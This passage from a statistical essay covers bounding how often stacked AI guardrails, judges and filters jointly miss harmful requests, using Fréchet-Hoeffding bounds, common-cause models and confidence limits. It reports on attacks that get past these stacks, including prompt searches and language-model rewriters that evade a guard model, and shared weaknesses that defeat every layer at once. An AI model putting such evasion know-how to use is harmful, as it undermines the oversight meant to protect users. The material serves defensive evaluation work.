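Bhardwaj and colleagues applied the certificate to four agents running the same model on 717 tasks. All four agents succeeded on 53.3% of the tasks. With ten moments (the four individual success rates and the six rates at which two agents succeed together), the certificate guaranteed only that all four succeed on at least 24.6%. Adding the four rates at which three agents succeed together raised the guarantee to 41.2%.

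| | Ten moments | Fourteen moments |
|---|---|---|
| Interval if the measured rates were exact | 50.8% to 55.7% | 52.7% to 53.4% |
| Certified lower bound | 24.6% | 41.2% |
| Certified upper bound | 60.9% | 59.6% |

This gain matters to the operator of a chain but much less to that of a guardrail stack. If all four agents succeed at least 41.2% of the time, one or more fail at most 58.8% of the time. This doesn't directly limit how often all four fail, which corresponds to the joint miss rate.

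To certify a stack, an analyst would replace successes with misses, so that the all-agent success rate becomes the joint miss rate. The analyst would then need the upper bound on that rate. With the same numbers, the four extra moments would reduce this bound only from 60.9% to 59.6%.

Pair rates can still lower the upper bound on the joint miss rate considerably. Suppose that tests on 1,000 harmful items gave the running example's single miss rates and the pair rates of 3%, 5% and 4%. With these six moments, the upper confidence limit for the smallest pair rate is about 4.7%, which is also the certified upper bound on the joint miss rate. With only the three single miss rates, the bound would be about 12.5%.

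Measuring more moments spreads the 5% allowance for error over more intervals, which makes each one wider. An additional moment can therefore make the certified bound worse, even though it would help if the rates were known exactly. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid this by fixing the widths in advance for the largest set of moments they might use. With ten moments, this precaution lowered their guarantee from 24.6% to 23.6%.

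The certificate also requires the test items to be independent draws from one population. A thousand variations on one jailbreak prompt contain less information than a thousand unrelated prompts, so treating them as independent would make the confidence intervals too narrow. Bhardwaj and colleagues found only slight dependence between successive tasks. When they recalculated the four-agent guarantee as if they had only two thirds as many tasks, it fell from 41.2% to 38.5%.

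### Assuming the direction or strength of dependence

Some analysts may assume that the layers' misses are positively dependent, for instance because the layers share training data. For two layers, this means φ is at least zero, so by the identity given earlier, the joint miss rate is at least the product baseline. For layers 1 and 2 in the running example, this assumption narrows the interval from [0, 0.10] to [0.012, 0.10].

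Assuming positive dependence doesn't help show that the stack is safe, because the upper bound on joint failure stays the same. It only implies that multiplying the miss rates gives an optimistic figure. Assuming negative dependence would be far more useful, because the product would then be the upper bound. But Yang's judges were clearly positively dependent, and the results for rules and judges were too imprecise to rule out positive dependence.

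With three layers, zero or positive correlation between every pair isn't enough to raise the lower bound to the product of the miss rates. The three pairwise independent layers in the earlier example could have no joint misses. The analyst has to assume something stronger, such as that layer 2 does no better than usual on items that layer 1 misses, and that layer 3 does no better than usual on items that both miss. The product of the three miss rates then can't exceed the joint miss rate.

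A limit on how strong the dependence can be does reduce the upper bound. If φ is at most c, then for two layers:

J ≤ p₁p₂ + c√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The smaller miss rate is still an upper bound, so the analyst uses the lower of the two bounds. Suppose c is 0.43 and the miss rates are 10% and 12%. The product is 0.012 and the square root is about 0.0975, so the upper bound is 0.012 + 0.43 × 0.0975 = 0.054. This is a little over half the original bound of 0.10. Each reduction of 0.1 in c would lower the new bound by about one percentage point.

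If the same limit applied to every pair in the three-layer stack, the upper bound would also be 5.4%, because the three layers can't all miss together more often than layers 1 and 2 do. Even a limit of zero for every pair would reduce the bound only to 1.2%.

The limit on the correlation is hard to justify. The 0.43 is an illustration, and some of Yang's pairs of judges had correlations as high as 0.60. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, proposes that developers estimate the correlations between layers' misses from red-team exercises, in which testers attack the system, and include them in the evidence for each release. A measured correlation is uncertain, so the limit should be the upper end of its confidence interval. But measuring the correlation between two layers also requires counting their joint misses, so the limit adds nothing for the items tested. It is useful only if it also holds in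 cases where the joint rate hasn't been measured.

Applying one pair's limit on φ to another pair is risky because φ depends on the miss rates. If the layers miss 1% and 20%, φ can't exceed about 0.20, so a limit of 0.43 would not narrow the interval. A limit on the odds ratio would still help somewhat. The 5.4% bound above corresponds to an odds ratio of about 15, and applying that limit to these layers reduces the upper bound from 1% to about 0.8%. Neither limit necessarily holds for a new pair of layers, and an attacker who finds a weakness that the layers share could invalidate both limits.

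### A common cause that defeats every layer

One can also assume that the layers usually err independently but occasionally fail for the same reason, such as a language none of them can process or an outage in a service they all use. Eslamimehr includes such a model in SAGE, a proposed architecture for controlling high-impact AI systems.

Let B be the event that the common cause is present, and suppose that its probability is at most γ. When B is absent, the layers miss independently, and layer j has a miss rate of at most εⱼ. The joint miss rate is the sum of two parts:

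J = Pr(B) × Pr(all miss, given B) + Pr(not B) × Pr(all miss, given not B)

In the worst case every layer misses whenever B occurs, so the first part is at most Pr(B). Without B, the probability that all the layers miss is at most the product of their εⱼ. Therefore:

J ≤ Pr(B) + (1 − Pr(B)) × ε₁ε₂…εₖ

The right-hand side increases with Pr(B), because the product is never more than 1. Replacing Pr(B) with its limit gives Eslamimehr's bound:

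J ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ε₂…εₖ

Adding layers reduces the product but leaves γ unchanged. If γ is 0.5% and every layer misses 10% of items when B is absent, the bound changes as follows:

| Layers | Product of the miss rates | Upper bound on J |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.495% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.5995% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.50100% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.50000% |

Layers after the third make almost no difference. An operator with a target of 0.4% could never certify this stack by adding layers or improving existing ones. Eslamimehr shows that meeting a target δ requires γ to be no larger than δ. The stack then meets the target if the product is at most (δ − γ)/(1 − γ).

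Suppose the target is 0.5% and the layers in the running example miss 10%, 12% and 20% of items when B is absent. If γ is 0.2%, the upper bound is 0.44% and the stack meets the target, but raising γ to 0.3% raises the bound to 0.54%, which is above the target.

Each εⱼ is a layer's miss rate on items unaffected by the common cause, so it can differ from the overall miss rate in an ordinary test, which may include affected items. In the earlier example where 1% of harmful items defeat every layer, overall miss rates of 10%, 12% and 20% correspond to about 9.1%, 11.1% and 19.2% on the other items. The joint miss rate is 1.19%. Using the overall rates in the formula gives 1.24%, which is slightly too high but safe. The overall rates are safe to use if no layer has a lower miss rate when the common cause is present.

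Reliability engineers use a related quantity, the beta factor β, which is the share of a component's failures that come from causes affecting all of its redundant copies at once. For k identical layers with an overall miss rate of p, γ equals βp, and the joint miss rate is roughly βp + ((1 − β)p)ᵏ. If p is 10% and β is 5%, then γ is 0.5% and three layers have a joint miss rate of about 0.59%.

The two versions differ when an engineer improves the layers. If β is fixed, halving every layer's miss rate also halves the share of items lost to the common cause, but if γ is fixed, that share doesn't change. Yang's test of extra cloud rules was closer to the fixed-γ case, since the rule-based layer's own miss rate fell but joint misses did not. This is only one result, but it is a reason to remeasure γ after an improvement rather than assume it has fallen in proportion.

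Independence when B is absent is also a strong assumption. Items usually vary in difficulty by degrees rather than dividing neatly into those that defeat every layer and those that the layers miss independently. If the layers' misses are still somewhat dependent when the common cause is absent, the true joint miss rate can exceed the bound.

Defining B broadly enough to include all the difficult items can make the bound useless. In the earlier example of easy and hard items, treating the hard 10% as a common cause gives an upper bound of 10.01% for two layers, slightly higher than the 10% bound already known from the separate miss rates. The true joint rate was 8.3%.

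Eslamimehr treats γ as a quantity to measure, but the paper's experiment compares how ten chat models responded to 84 test cases and doesn't measure how often a set of guardrails fails together. Estimating γ may also be nearly as hard as estimating the joint miss rate, because both depend on rare items that every guardrail misses.

Eslamimehr proposes reducing γ by using layers that differ in vendor, training data and input type. The formula shows why reducing γ is necessary, but not which of these differences would reduce it. In the measured stacks, using different vendors did not reliably help, while combining rules with a judge seemed to help.

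### Fitted dependence models

Instead of bounding the joint miss rate, an analyst can estimate it by fitting a copula to the miss rates of single layers and pairs of layers. A common choice is the one-factor Gaussian copula, which gives each layer a score that is partly shared with the other layers and partly its own. A layer fails when its score is below a threshold, and the pair rates determine how large the shared part is. The result is a single number with a confidence interval, which looks much more informative than the range of rates that different couplings allow.

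The number depends on the shape of the model as well as on the data. Bhardwaj and colleagues demonstrate this with three components that each fail 40% of the time, where every pair fails together 26.5% of the time. A Gaussian copula can match these rates exactly. So can a second distribution, which they found with the linear program:

| Number of components that fail | Gaussian copula | Alternative |
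|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| One | 21.9% | 40.4% |
| Two | 18.5% | 0% |
| Three | 20.4% | 26.5% |

In the alternative distribution, whenever two components fail, the third fails too. All three therefore fail together as often as any pair does, which is the worst case that the pair rates allow. If these were guardrails, the Gaussian model would give a joint miss rate of 20.4% when the true rate was 26.5%. No amount of data on single layers and pairs could reveal the error, because both distributions predict the same failure rates for them.

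If the Gaussian model is wrong, collecting more data makes its confidence bound less trustworthy. Bhardwaj and colleagues considered a lower confidence bound on the rate at which all three components succeed. This rate is 39.2% under the Gaussian model and 33.0% under the alternative. Suppose the alternative is true. With a small sample, the margin below the Gaussian estimate may be wide enough to put the bound below 33.0%. As the sample grows, the margin shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, but the gap of 6.2 percentage points stays the same, so the bound will almost certainly end up above the true rate.

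They checked this by simulating 200 studies at each of four sample sizes and counting how often the confidence bound was valid. It should have been valid in about 95% of them.

| Tasks per study | Valid when the model is correct | Valid under the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 95% | 36% |
| 500 | 96% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 94% | 1% |

The linear-programming bound was valid in all 1,600 simulated studies. It is lower than the fitted bound because it allows for every distribution that agrees with the data, including the alternative. An upper confidence bound on joint failure from the Gaussian model would go wrong in the same way, because the model underestimates joint failure by 6.2 points, the same amount by which it overestimates joint success.

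The comparison with a correctly specified model shows that the statistical method itself works. An earlier version of the paper reported the collapse from a simulation that drew its data from the Gaussian copula. Bhardwaj and colleagues explain that this simulation could not have shown the effect, because the fitted model was correct, and they replaced it.

They chose the alternative distribution to be as unfavourable as possible, so it doesn't show how wrong a Gaussian model would be for a typical stack. Its pattern is still plausible, since it resembles a common cause that defeats every component 26.5% of the time, with at most one component failing otherwise. A milder departure from the Gaussian model would produce a smaller gap, and the confidence bound would become unreliable only at a larger sample size.

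Running all three components on the same tasks would expose the problem quickly. The Gaussian model predicts that exactly two will fail on 18.5% of tasks, whereas under the alternative this never happens. But that test would also count joint failures directly, so the analyst would no longer need the model to estimate them. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore report the fitted figure only as a diagnostic, not a guarantee. If it is far from the linear-programming bound, the single and pair rates leave much undetermined, and measuring how often larger sets of components fail together could narrow the range.

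## From test results to bounds that hold in deployment

The interval [0, 0.10] for the three-layer example assumes true miss rates of 10%, 12% and 20%. A test gives only the number of misses on a limited set of items, which may differ from the inputs the stack receives in deployment. Standard statistical methods can account for the limited number of items, but differences between test and deployment inputs require other methods.

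### The smallest observed miss rate

The smallest observed miss rate underestimates the worst-case bound on average, as in the earlier example with five test items per group. Larger tests reduce this bias but don't remove it. Suppose three layers each miss exactly 10% of harmful items, and each vendor tests its own layer on a separate set of 500. The smallest of the three observed rates averages about 8.9% and is below the true 10% in about 86% of cases. With ten such layers, the smallest rate averages about 8%.

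Economists face the same problem when several estimated upper bounds apply to one quantity. *Intersection Bounds* (Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen, 2009) explains that the smallest estimate tends to be too low in finite samples, and that this bias can be severe when some estimates are less precise than others. The usual standard error doesn't reveal the bias because it reflects only the uncertainty in the smallest estimate, as *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024) points out.

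The bias is small when one layer is clearly the best. In the running example, with 500 items per layer, the smallest observed rate averages about 9.8%. But even an unbiased estimate would be too low about half the time, so a safety bound needs a margin.

### An upper limit from separate tests

The Clopper-Pearson method calculates that margin from the exact binomial distribution. For a layer with 50 misses in 500 items, the 95% upper limit is 12.5%, the miss rate at which 50 or fewer misses would occur 5% of the time.

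The smallest of three such limits could have more than a 5% chance of being too low, because each limit has its own 5% chance. Bhardwaj and colleagues' certificate uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% equally, here among the three layers. Let Uⱼ be the upper limit for layer j, calculated with an error probability of 5%/3. The smallest limit is below the joint miss rate J only if some Uⱼ is below J. Since J is never more than layer j's miss rate pⱼ, that Uⱼ is also below pⱼ, which happens with probability at most 5%/3 for each layer. Adding these probabilities across the three layers shows that the smallest limit is below J with probability at most 5%.

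If the three layers in the example record 50, 60 and 100 misses on separate sets of 500 items, the limits are:

| Layer | Misses in 500 | Observed miss rate | Corrected upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10% | 13.2% |
| 2 | 60 | 12% | 15.5% |
| 3 | 100 | 20% | 24.1% |

With 95% confidence, the joint miss rate is at most 13.2%, no matter how the layers' misses overlap. The correction raises this limit only slightly. If the stack had ten layers and layer 1 was still the best, the limit would be about 13.9%. An analyst who names layer 1 as the best before seeing these results, perhaps because of a pilot test, doesn't need the correction and can use 12.5%.

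Confidence limits also stop a very small test from setting the bound. Suppose a fourth vendor tested its layer on 20 items and recorded one miss. The layer's observed miss rate of 5% is the lowest of the four, but its corrected upper limit is about 28%, so Layer 1 still sets the bound. That bound rises to 13.4% because the correction now covers four layers.

### Counting joint misses directly

A co-run test needs only one confidence limit, because the tester counts joint misses directly. If all three layers judge the same 500 items and no item gets past all three, the 95% upper limit on J is about 0.6%. With one joint miss, it is about 0.95%. The separate tests could only establish a limit of 13.2%, although both designs use 1,500 verdicts. Even if all three layers missed the same 50 items, the most that layer 1's miss count allows, the co-run limit would be 12.5%.

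The calculation for a test without joint misses is short. If the true joint miss rate is J, the chance that n independent items produce no joint miss is (1 − J)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for J gives the limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Srivastava lists how many clean trials are enough for three common targets, and the binomial distribution gives the numbers for a test with one joint miss:

| Joint miss rate to rule out | Items needed with no joint miss | Items needed with one joint miss |
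|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Each tenfold reduction in the target requires about ten times as many items. A stack whose true joint miss rate is half the target has only about a 22% chance of completing the clean test without a joint miss, so most such stacks would fail even though they meet the target.

The tester must choose the number of items in advance. Someone who sees a joint miss at item 250 and keeps testing until the result looks good enough can no longer rely on the limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a method for chains of agents that allows stopping at any time, and it also works for joint misses. To show that J is below 1%, a tester could start with a score of 1, multiply it by about 1.00505 whenever the stack stops an item, and halve it whenever an item gets past every layer. If J is exactly 1%, the expected change at each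 step is zero, since 0.99 × 1.00505 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 1. If J is higher, the score tends to fall. In either case, Ville's inequality limits the chance that the score ever reaches 20 to one in 20, so the tester can stop and claim success as soon as it does. A run with no joint misses takes 595 items, compared with 299 when the number is fixed in advance, and each joint miss adds about 138 more. Other multipliers can shorten a run with no misses but make each miss add more items, or the reverse.

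A table of verdicts doesn't show whether the layers judged the same items. Suppose an analyst takes three separate tests of 500 items, puts the columns side by side and counts the rows in which all three layers missed. Each row combines unrelated items, so on average about 1.2 rows will show a joint miss (500 × 0.0024), however strongly the layers' misses are coupled. There is a 30% chance that no row will, in which case the analyst would report a limit of 0.6% without any evidence of how often the layers miss the same item. To guard against this mistake, Bhardwaj and colleagues' software uses the direct count only when the user states that the components ran together.

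### One population and one definition of a miss

Suppose half of the harmful requests in a deployment are plain and half are disguised. A filter's vendor tests it on plain requests and reports a miss rate of 3%. A judge's vendor tests it on disguised requests and reports 12%. A buyer who takes the smaller figure as the worst case concludes that at most 3% of harmful requests can get past both. But neither vendor has measured the other half of the table:

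| Harmful requests | Filter misses | Judge misses | Most that can get past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (half) | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| Disguised (half) | 25% | 12% | 12% |
| All | 14% | 8% | 7.5% |

The joint miss rate can be as high as 7.5%, two and a half times the buyer's figure. Larger vendor tests wouldn't help, because they would only narrow the confidence interval around 3%, which is correct for plain requests but not for the deployment.

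The differences between real test sets can be much larger. Yang's rule-based layer missed 6.2% of its own tuning set, but on the other research team's code snippets, at least six times that share got past both the rule layer and the best judge. A buyer therefore can't treat 6.2% as the worst case for any stack containing that layer. Results varied even more for one of the filters that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, which measures how unlikely a prompt's wording is. It blocked every attack prompt that ended in a machine-generated string of odd text but missed all 100 fluent attack prompts.

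False-alarm rates depend on the population too. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one probe's threshold to block about 1% of a general collection of instructions. At that threshold, the probe blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in their benchmark, which resemble harmful ones.

All the miss rates must also use the same definition of a miss. Yang's GPT-5.5 judge has a miss rate of 1.4% when requests for review count as catches. If an operator without reviewers combined that rate with stricter figures for the other layers, the worst-case bound would appear to be 1.4%, but GPT-5.5 and Opus both failed to stop 27 of the 560 actions, or 4.8%.

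A layer can change between the test and the deployment, or during the test. Yang sent 112 batches of actions to one version of Opus, but an older version answered 50 of them. In 36 of those batches, only the model name recorded with each response revealed the substitution. It affected 79% of the harmful actions in the cloud set but only 32% of those in the tuning set, so comparing the judge's miss rates on the two sets would partly have meant comparing two models.

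For this reason, Bhardwaj and colleagues limit each certificate to the mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents that were tested. Srivastava proposes that each test result come with a list of the components it depends on. By default, a minor update to a critical component would require a new test before anyone used the result for another decision, and a major change would invalidate the result. These defaults are suggestions, and Srivastava has no data on whether they are strict enough.

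### Layers that run in sequence

Many stacks run a cheap layer first and send only what it passes to a more expensive one. For two layers in sequence:

J = p₁ × (layer 2's miss rate on the items that layer 1 passed)

However the layers' failures are related, the joint miss rate equals layer 1's miss rate times layer 2's miss rate on the requests layer 1 passes. Suppose 10,000 harmful requests arrive, layer 1 passes 1,000 of them, and layer 2 misses 370 of those. The joint miss rate is 0.10 × 0.37 = 3.7%. Replacing the 37% with layer 2's overall miss rate would assume that the layers fail independently.

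An operator who knew which requests were harmful could calculate J for the existing stack from logs that stop at the first block. But those logs wouldn't determine layer 2's overall miss rate, because layer 2 never checked the 9,000 requests that layer 1 blocked. It might have blocked all or none of them, so its miss rate could be anywhere from 3.7% to 93.7%. So the logs can't show how much harm would get through if the operator removed or replaced layer 1. Reversing the order of the layers wouldn't change J, as long as neither layer alters the request, but it would change how many requests reach the layer that uses more compute.

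In deployment the operator doesn't know which requests were harmful, so the 370 joint misses are mixed in with all the other requests that both layers passed. If both layers passed a million requests in total, a random audit of 10,000 would find 3.7 of the joint misses on average. The other missing part of the table is easier to fill in, because the operator can run layer 2 on a random sample of the requests that layer 1 blocked, without releasing them.

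Logs can narrow the interval even when no item has verdicts from two layers. Tabri derives the sharp bounds for such records when the layers' overall miss rates are known from another source. Suppose two layers would miss 10% and 12% of all harmful items, but a router sends each item only to whichever layer suits it better. Out of 100 harmful items, each layer receives 50, and layer 1 misses one while layer 2 misses two. Any item that both layers would miss must be among those three, so if the operator ran both layers on everything, the joint miss rate would be at most 3%. The separate miss rates alone give an upper bound of 10%. If the router chose at random, the layers would miss about five and six of their items, and the logs wouldn't lower that bound. Tabri treats the rates as exact, so an operator would also have to allow for sampling error.

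### Layers that alter the input

Some safeguards rewrite a request, add instructions to it or change how the model answers. Later layers then receive different inputs from the ones they were tested on, so the worst-case bound may not hold.

Suppose layer 1 passes 10% of harmful requests and cleans up the text of those it passes. Layer 2 misses only 5% of the original requests, but it relies on odd characters that the cleaning removes, so it misses 60% of the cleaned ones. The joint miss rate J is 0.10 × 0.60 = 6%, which exceeds the 5% maximum calculated from the separate tests. Layer 1's 10% miss rate is still a valid upper bound because layer 1 receives the original requests both in its test and in the stack. A layer's separate miss rate is a valid upper bound on J only if the layer receives the same input in the stack as in its test.

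Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack includes two safeguards of this kind, the system prompt that encourages refusals and the comparison of altered copies. When they ran 100 harmless prompts through each of the seven safeguards separately, at least one safeguard led to a refusal on 60 of them. The assembled stack refused 83. No safeguard alone had caused a refusal on the other 23, so the stack could not have refused them if its safeguards had worked as they did separately. On another 400 harmless prompts, the stack refused 398.

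A layer that alters prompts might let more harm through than no layer at all. On 100 adversarial prompts, Llama-2 gave a harmful answer to 42 without any safeguard and to 53 with the safeguard that compares altered copies of the prompt. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that small alterations may disturb the model's tendency to refuse, so that most copies receive a harmful answer and the safeguard returns one of those.

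### Three ways to measure a stack under attack

When an adversary can reword a request, "how often do all the safeguards fail?" has more than one meaning. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities, which they admit an earlier version of their own paper had confused:

| Quantity | How a tester measures it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shared behaviours | Attack each safeguard separately, using different prompts for the same forbidden request | Whether an adversary can get the same kind of help past each safeguard |
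| Shared inputs | Give the same prompts to every safeguard | How often one prompt gets past all of them |
| Assembled stack | Attack the complete stack | What the adversary achieves against the deployed system |

The Fréchet-Hoeffding interval in its basic form describes shared inputs, and a deployer wants to know about the assembled stack. Separate attacks on each safeguard measure only shared behaviours. It is tempting to estimate the third quantity from the first by counting the requests on which every separate attack succeeded. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this estimate with direct attacks on the assembled stack, using 300 attempts for each stack (100 requests, three times each):

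| Stack | Model | Estimate from separate attacks | Best safeguard alone | Assembled stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | Vicuna | 1.7% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Six, without the guard model | Vicuna | 47.3% | 64.7% | 57.3% |
| Two wording filters | Vicuna | 65% | 72.0% | 72.3% |
| Two probes | Vicuna | 67% | 72.7% | 74.7% |
| Probe and refusal prompt | Vicuna | 67% | 73.0% | 75.7% |
| Wording filter and altered copies | Vicuna | 59% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
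| Six, without the guard model | Llama-2 | 1.3% | 5.3% | 6.3% |

The estimate was too low in every row, and the difference is statistically significant in all but the first, where the guard model stopped almost everything and left little to compare. For the six safeguards on Vicuna, the estimated improvement over the best safeguard alone was 17.4 percentage points, while the measured improvement of the assembled stack was 7.4.

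Some of this gap probably comes from luck in the searches. The estimate counts a request only if every separate search succeeded, so one unlucky search removes it. Against Vicuna with no safeguard, a search succeeded on about 74% of requests, and the results of two runs had a correlation of 0.62. By the identity for two layers, both runs would succeed on about 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 67% of requests. Two layers that did nothing would therefore have an estimate of about 67%, although an attack on the pair would succeed on about 74% of requests. That is close to what happened with the two probes, neither of which blocked any prompt from the searches against it.

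The four pairs and the six-safeguard stack on Llama-2 each let slightly more through than their best safeguard did alone, which seems to break the worst-case bound. The differences are at most 2.7 points and could be due to chance, and two of the pairs contain a safeguard that alters what the model receives. The bound also applies only to the highest miss rate any attack could achieve against each safeguard, and a search may not find that attack.

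### Worst-case rates over all attacks

Suppose the layers are fixed and work in parallel, so that each judges the original item and its verdict doesn't depend on the others. Let a stand for one way of attacking the stack, which determines the prompt for each forbidden request. Under that attack, layer j has a miss rate of pⱼ(a) and the stack has a joint miss rate of J(a). Let pⱼ* be layer j's highest miss rate over all possible attacks. For every attack and every layer:

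J(a) ≤ pⱼ(a) ≤ pⱼ*

The left-hand inequality is the usual worst-case bound for a single population of items, and the right-hand one follows from the definition of pⱼ*. Since both hold for every attack, even an adversary who knows all the layers can't achieve a joint miss rate above the smallest pⱼ*. This upper bound holds even if each layer has a different worst attack.

The lower bound does not survive, for the same reason that 46% was not a valid lower bound for the two wording filters on shared prompts. Suppose only two attacks are possible:

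| | Attack A | Attack B | Worst over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 misses | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| Layer 2 misses | 5% | 90% | 90% |
| Most that can get past both | 5% | 5% | 90% (using only the worst rates) |

Putting the two worst rates into the formula for the lower bound gives 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 80%, but neither attack can get more than 5% of requests past both layers. Even choosing between attacks A and B for each request could not raise the joint rate above 10%, because each attack works on at most 5% of requests. The upper bound of 90% is valid but of little use here. Taking the smaller of the two layers' miss rates under each attack, and then the largest of those values, would give a much better bound, but that requires testing both layers against the same attacks.

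The larger difficulty is measuring pⱼ*. A tester can only run particular searches, and any search that misses the best attack understates the rate. The error can be large, as it was for Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model. Their main search recombined sentences from a fixed pool and got 3.0% of attempts past the guard. A second search, in which another language model read the target's replies and rewrote the prompt, got 19.3% past with about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts. At least one of the two searches succeeded on 64 of the 300 attempts, so an adversary who could use either would reach at least 21.3%.

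The 95% confidence interval for the main search, 1.6% to 5.6%, would not have warned the tester, because it correctly describes how much that search's result could vary by chance but doesn't allow for a different kind of search. Successful attacks show that pⱼ* is at least as high as the observed rate, apart from sampling error, but an unsuccessful search doesn't show that it is low. When the stack of seven safeguards on Llama-2 let nothing through in 300 attempts, Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore reported that they had found no successful attack within their search budget, not that the miss rate was zero. Other researchers have defeated complete safeguard pipelines by attacking their stages in turn.

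An adversary can also keep trying. Srivastava calculates that if each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of 100 attempts succeeds 63% of the time. A persistent attacker can therefore be more likely than not to get through even when the joint miss rate for a single attempt is low. Variations on one request are unlikely to be independent, which could lower the figure, but an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than 63%.

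## What the interval can and cannot decide about deployment

Before deploying a stack, an operator has to choose t, the highest joint miss rate it can tolerate. If it expects 500 harmful requests a month and can accept at most five getting past every layer, t is 1%. If attackers double their requests, t falls to 0.5%, so a stack that was safe enough may no longer be, even though its layers haven't changed. Srivastava warns that the number of attempts isn't stable, because it responds to the system and its controls.

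### Accept, reject or undecided

Comparing t with the Fréchet-Hoeffding interval gives three possible outcomes:

- If the worst-case bound is at most t, the operator can accept the stack.
- If the best-case bound is above t, the operator should reject it.
- Otherwise, the separate miss rates leave the decision open.

The running example gives the first and third outcomes, depending on t, and two very poor layers give the second:

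| Miss rates | t | Interval | Product baseline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 12%, 20% | 10% | 0% to 10% | 0.24% | Accept |
| 10%, 12%, 20% | 1% | 0% to 10% | 0.24% | Undecided |
| 90%, 95% | 50% | 85% to 90% | 85.5% | Reject |

In the second row, an operator who multiplied the miss rates would accept the stack, because the product is a quarter of the target. In the other two rows, multiplying leads to the same decision as the interval. The two methods always agree when the whole interval lies on one side of the target, because the product lies inside the interval. Multiplying therefore leads to a decision that the interval can't support only when the interval straddles the target, and that decision depends entirely on the assumption of independence.

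When the target falls between the bounds, no rule based only on the guardrails' separate miss rates can determine whether the stack meets it. The bounds are sharp, so the same miss rates are consistent with a joint failure rate that meets the target and with one that exceeds it.

The first row also assumes that layer 1's true miss rate is exactly 10%. If the operator has only seen 50 misses in 500 items, the 95% upper limit is 12.5%, which is too high to settle the decision. A test of that size would establish a rate of at most 10% only if layer 1 missed no more than 38 items, or 7.6%. Srivastava's R-BED procedure requires this kind of margin, because it counts a claim about a rate as supported only if the upper confidence limit is at or below a threshold the tester fixed in advance. In a worked example with invented results and a threshold of 10%, no failures in 25 attempts leaves the claim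 unresolved because the upper limit is 13.7%, while no failures in 60 attempts supports the claim because the limit falls to 6.0%.

The same three outcomes apply when an operator sets a limit on losses instead of misses. Iskandar's linear programs bound the probability that a risk model's output stays below a given threshold when nobody knows how some of its inputs depend on each other. The operator can compare both bounds with the probability it requires.

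### When one layer would be enough

The worst-case bound equals the smallest miss rate, so separate tests can certify a stack only if one of its layers meets the target on its own. The operator could then switch off every other layer without weakening the guarantee. The other layers may still stop a great deal of harm, but the separate tests don't establish that they do.

If no single layer meets the target, the layers' separate miss rates aren't enough to show that the stack does. This conflicts with the usual reason for stacking, which is that no single technique is dependable enough. Dung and Mai give this reason for preferring defence in depth to what they call the unitary model, which seeks safety from a single extremely dependable technique.

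The interval can justify rejecting a stack only if its layers fail more than half the time on average. For k layers, the best-case bound exceeds the threshold t only if the mean miss rate is above 1 − (1 − t)/k, which is 50.5% for two layers when t is 1%.

Most stacks that anyone would consider deploying fall between these extremes, so the decision depends on how often the layers miss the same actions. Given their separate miss rates in Yang's tests, the rule-based layer and Opus could have jointly missed anywhere from 0 to 61 of the 560 harmful actions, and so could Opus and Sonnet. With t at 5%, or 28 actions, those rates are not enough to decide whether to accept either pair. When Yang ran the layers on the same actions, the first pair jointly missed 1.3% and the second 9.5%. The 95% confidence interval is entirely below 5% for the first pair and entirely above it for the second, so an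 operator facing similar actions should accept the first and reject the second.

### Adding a second layer

Suppose an operator already runs layer 1, which misses 10% of harmful items and blocks 2% of harmless ones, and is considering adding layer 2, which misses 12% and blocks 3%. The two layers together would miss between 0% and 10% of harmful items and block between 3% and 5% of harmless ones. Adding layer 2 would block between 0 and 10 percentage points more of the harmful items and between 1 and 3 points more of the harmless ones.

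The only guaranteed effect is an increase in false alarms. The coupling for harmful items doesn't restrict the coupling for harmless ones, so the operator might gain 10 points of protection while false alarms rise by 1 point, or gain no protection while they rise by 3.

A new layer is guaranteed to reduce misses only if its miss rate is lower than the existing layer's. If layer 1 missed 10% and layer 2 missed 6%, adding layer 2 would cut misses by at least 4 percentage points. But replacing layer 1 with layer 2 would also cut them by 4 points, with no more false alarms than running both. Separate miss rates therefore never guarantee that two layers together will miss less than the better one alone.

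Yang's results include added layers near both ends of the range. The three-judge stacks that included GPT-5.5 let through 19 to 25 harmful actions, counting requests for review as misses. Adding the rule-based layer stopped 17 to 22 of these, while adding the remaining judge stopped zero to six. The rule-based layer's own miss rate was 13.9%, slightly higher than the judges' average of 13.3%.

### Three criteria for an undecided case

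An operator who can't run more tests still has to decide whether to add layer 2. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, and that one miss is as bad as 50 false alarms. If each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 50, layer 1 alone has a total loss of 698 (10 misses and 198 false alarms). With both layers, the loss could be as low as 297 (no misses and 297 false alarms) or as high as 995 (10 misses and 495 false alarms).

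Although the worst-case criterion sounds cautious, an operator who follows it uses fewer safeguards. The highest possible cost is 698 without layer 2 and 995 with it, so the operator leaves layer 2 out. The choice would be the same however serious the harm, even if one miss counted as much as a million false alarms, because in the worst case layer 2 prevents no misses and still blocks harmless requests.

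An operator using minimax regret picks the option with the smaller maximum loss relative to the alternative. Leaving layer 2 out could cost up to 698 − 297 = 401 more than adding it, while adding it could cost up to 995 − 698 = 297 more than leaving it out, so the operator adds layer 2.

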